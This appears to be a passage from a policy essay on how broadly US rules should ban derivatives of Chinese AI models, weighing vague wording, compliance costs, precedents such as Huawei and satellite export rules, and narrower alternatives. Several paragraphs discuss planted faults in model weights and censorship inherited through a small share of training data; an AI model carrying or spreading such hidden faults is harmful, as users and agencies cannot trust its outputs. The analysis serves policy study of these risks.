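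Unclear wording can make companies give up products that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a contractor saves $300,000 a year by using a lawful derivative, and its lawyers estimate a 2% chance that the government will treat the product as prohibited and debar the company. If debarment would cost $40 million, the expected loss is $800,000, so the contractor drops the product.

Lawyers' advice about Anthropic suggests that this effect is real. After Hegseth's announcement, several law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that Pentagon contractors might do best to re-evaluate their relationship with the company. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome said one step contractors could take was to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Neither example shows how many companies stopped using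 them.

The government's reading of the section 3252 designation was narrower than many contractors had feared. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that Justice Department lawyers conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Contractors learned this only because Anthropic sued. The phrase "developed using" in the DeepSeek order might cover that kind of software, but DHS has not had to explain the phrase in court.

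Broad wording has a purpose, because a precise list of prohibited derivatives would show evaders which kinds they could still make, and a definition written in 2026 may not cover methods developed by 2028. DHS could keep the broad phrase and reduce the harm by publishing worked examples and answering companies' questions in advance.

Vague definitions do more harm when the penalties are severe. McGuireWoods' *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI* notes that Senator Hawley's definition of AI could arguably include a basic search engine. His bill would allow fines of up to $100 million for companies. It would also bar individual offenders from federal financial assistance for five years, so a student who downloaded a prohibited file could in principle lose student aid.

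These costs would be higher for small developers relative to their size. A $100,000 review of a product's lineage is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue, but 10% for one with $1 million. Researchers often have no budget for such a review, although the government needs them to test whether the hazards are real. The studies of R1's censorship were possible because anyone could download the weights.

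The current federal rules don't apply to small companies that don't sell to the government, and the Pentagon can waive its ban for research. Exempting small suppliers altogether would be risky, because a flaw in a small company's product can do as much damage inside an agency as one in a large company's. Public funding for replacements would be better, though it would cost taxpayers more.

Finally, a company may learn of a rule after the deadline to request an exception has passed. On one reading of the DeepSeek order, the 60-day period for requests ended before DHS published the order. DHS could answer that the deadline applies to agencies, which may have had the order since July. But agencies often have to ask makers what their products contain, and few makers would have known to prepare an answer.

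The supply-chain act also provides for notice only to the company named in an order, so DeepSeek had a right to object beforehand but Perplexity did not. The Anthropic rulings give little guidance here. Lin held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting, while the appeals court accepted prompt notice and a later chance to respond, and neither court had to consider a company whose product falls under an order against another company.

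### The case for a broad rule

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China argue that Washington already knows from experience that delay is expensive. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but small carriers went on buying it. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 to replace the equipment and about $3.1 billion more in December 2024, after the Federal Communications Commission found that the first sum would cover only about 40% of the approved costs.

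The chairmen see the same pattern in the cheap drones of the Chinese company DJI. Police departments, farmers and power grid operators already relied on them when the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. Chinese AI models could spread further than either, because a developer can copy and rename one without buying anything.

Their argument for acting early rests on comparing the cost of removing the models now with the expected cost of removing them later. If removal would cost ten times as much later, for example, removing them now is cheaper whenever the chance of having to do it later is above one in ten. The gap between the two costs should grow as people build derivatives of derivatives and the records get worse. A rule limited to DeepSeek's own products would let the gap grow unless agencies also had to look inside other companies' products.

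A broad rule has other advantages. An official can apply "no descendants of R1" without deciding how dangerous each descendant is, and a company gains nothing by renaming the model or adding a little training. The rule also gives sellers a reason to ask their suppliers about a product's base model, which buyers can rarely do. Some of the evidence may be classified, so the government may have good reasons for the rule that it can't publish.

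Hazards can also appear too quickly for case-by-case review to handle. The chairmen cite an American developer's September 2026 report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen also cite the South Korean bank breaches.

The comparison with Huawei supports acting early more strongly than it supports covering every derivative. The $5 billion went to physical equipment and crews to install it across large rural areas. Replacing a model is mostly software work, and DoorDash expected most of its replacements to be quick. Nobody has published an estimate of what removing Chinese models from the American economy would cost, so the ratio of ten is only an illustration. The calculation also leaves out what companies would save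 in the meantime by using the cheaper models.

### Industry groups and their critics

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies, urged lawmakers at the start of December to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that companies across industry sectors benefit from these models, including through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). BSA had already supported some restrictions in a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, which asked for rules based on risk and on each company's role, with narrowly tailored safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security (BSA, 2026).

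A joint industry statement, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse" but opposes prohibition, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This difficulty supports the chairmen's worry about derivatives spreading undetected, but it also implies that penalties would miss many of them. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the 32 signatories want targeted legal remedies for unlawful distillation instead of sweeping restrictions on the technique.

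Most of these companies have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps to predict its position, because chip sellers gain from having more models in use, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. Xinhua lists OpenAI among the signatories, however, so the prediction isn't perfect.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models as such would be a terrible idea, but he wants the government to test them as it tests closed models and ban those that fail. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run the models on large cloud services,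 and that American law can apply to both.

Each is probably right about different users. Closing the easy routes would deter casual users, as happened when the Tornado Cash websites went offline, but a determined attacker needs only one copy. MacCarthy also doesn't say what should happen to a fine-tune of a model that failed its test. An automatic ban would cover even fine-tunes that fixed the problem, but giving every fine-tune a fresh test would let people keep submitting slightly altered copies.

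### Orders to delete models

American regulators have faced a similar question about models trained on unlawfully obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos from deactivated accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2023, in a case over face recognition in shops, the commission required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images and the algorithms built from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

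In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend accepts that deleting a model trained on unlawful data deters misuse and stops continuing harm. But he objects that the remedy applies however little the unlawful data contributed to the model. Deleting a model that cost $10 million to train destroys a $10 million asset, whether all of its training data was unlawful or only a thousandth of it.

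He would have courts treat deletion as an equitable remedy, which they adapt to the circumstances. They would consider how much the company knew and how blameworthy it was, whether deletion would hurt the company far more than it helped the people wronged, and whether a narrower remedy would work. A company that hid R1 in its product after reading the DeepSeek order would do badly. One that had innocently bought a product containing R1 would do much better, especially if it could replace the model.

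The size of the contribution still isn't a reliable guide to the harm. R1's censored answers about Taiwan made up only 3% of the training examples in the Qwen experiment, yet they made the model censor its answers to nearly every new question on the subject. The deletion orders also bind companies that regulators accuse of wrongdoing, whereas a rule on derivatives can bind people who merely built on someone else's work.

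### One controlled part in a satellite

American arms-export law is much stricter about components than ordinary export controls are, and it has no equivalent of their de minimis threshold. If a foreign manufacturer builds even one part from the US list of controlled munitions into a product, it generally needs American permission to re-export the whole product. Exporters call this the see-through rule because officials look through the finished product to the part inside.

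The rule became important for the space industry in 1999, when Congress put commercial communications satellites and their parts on the munitions list. Lawmakers worried that American companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. After the change, a European company needed US government approval to launch a satellite from China if the satellite contained even one listed American part.

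American manufacturers lost business. *The Economist* reported in 2008 that the American share of commercial satellite-making had averaged 83% before 1999 and since fallen to 50%. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, space companies blamed the arms rules for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. These figures probably overstate the rules' effect, because the companies estimated their own losses, demand for satellites fell after the telecoms crash of 2001, and European competitors were improving anyway.

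Foreign manufacturers' behaviour is better evidence that the rule mattered. The European company now called Thales Alenia Space designed satellites specifically to avoid the rule, advertised them as free of controlled American parts, and launched several on Chinese rockets. The State Department later found that they did contain some controlled parts, because the American electronics company Aeroflex had classified them wrongly. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million settlement in 2013. A software company that relies on a stranger's model card to check a model's origins is even more exposed to this kind of error.

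In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list. Foreign products bound for most destinations may now contain a limited share of American satellite parts, but the limit for China is still zero.

The satellite rule is an imperfect guide to a ban on derivatives of Chinese models, because the two restrict trade in opposite directions. The satellite rule gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American parts. A ban on derivatives of Kimi would take a cheap input away from American companies like Cursor, but foreign customers could still buy from those companies. China's draft export controls resemble the satellite rule more closely because they would cover any model that contains restricted technology. If Beijing applied them strictly, foreign developers might start advertising models with no Chinese weights.

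### Narrower rules

A rule could be limited to derivatives to which the government's reason for the restriction applies. To protect prompts, DHS could prohibit any product that sends them to DeepSeek's servers, whoever made the product. To deal with hidden faults, it could restrict models derived from DeepSeek's weights only in sensitive systems. An agency could then keep R1 1776 on its own server for low-risk work. However, officials would have to know how each product works, and the rule would not cover hazards that nobody had thought of.

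Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes assessing risk model by model and restricting only the most dangerous ones, with independent oversight. That is practical for a few dozen new base models a year, but not for derivatives. Reviewing the 200,000 models derived from Qwen would take about 1,700 person-years at two working days each. Officials would have to assess a sample, or only the derivatives that agencies use.

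Thresholds would exempt models that contain only a trace of the restricted one and spare small developers from investigating every minor ingredient. But these thresholds measure quantity, and a small quantity can pass on the whole hazard, as the censored answers about Taiwan did. A well-funded company can also train past a computing threshold without fixing anything. A threshold based on use, such as the number of people a product serves or the sensitivity of its data, would avoid that problem but still leave small users of a faulty model unprotected.

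A safe harbour is a government promise not to penalise companies that meet certain conditions. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed one for open weights. A safe harbour for derivatives could require a company to name the base model and have an independent laboratory test the exact files it sells. The laboratory's certificate should lapse if the company changes the files, because even quantising them can undo a repair, as it did with R1 1776.

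Unlike penalties alone, testing would give companies a reason to disclose a model's ancestry. It would also certify some faulty models. If 10 of 1,000 models are faulty and the laboratory catches 90% of those, one faulty model gets a certificate. That may be acceptable for ordinary flaws, but nobody knows the detection rate for carefully planted faults, and it could be far below 90%.

A government could also keep a broad rule but give people longer to comply. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, about as long as DoorDash allowed for its slowest replacement, so a similar period for derivatives seems reasonable. A company could use the time to find and test a substitute. The hazard would remain during that period, although an agency could disconnect the product from outside networks. Long deadlines also make claims of urgency harder to believe. Anthropic made this argument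 in court when the Pentagon called Claude a security risk but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

Disclosure interferes least with companies' choices. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies could still use Kimi or R1, and their customers could decide whether they cared. But a warning about Chinese models in general doesn't tell customers which products contain one, so the law would also need to make companies name the base model. Even then, customers would have to judge technical risks that specialists disagree about, and a product with a planted fault would stay on sale.
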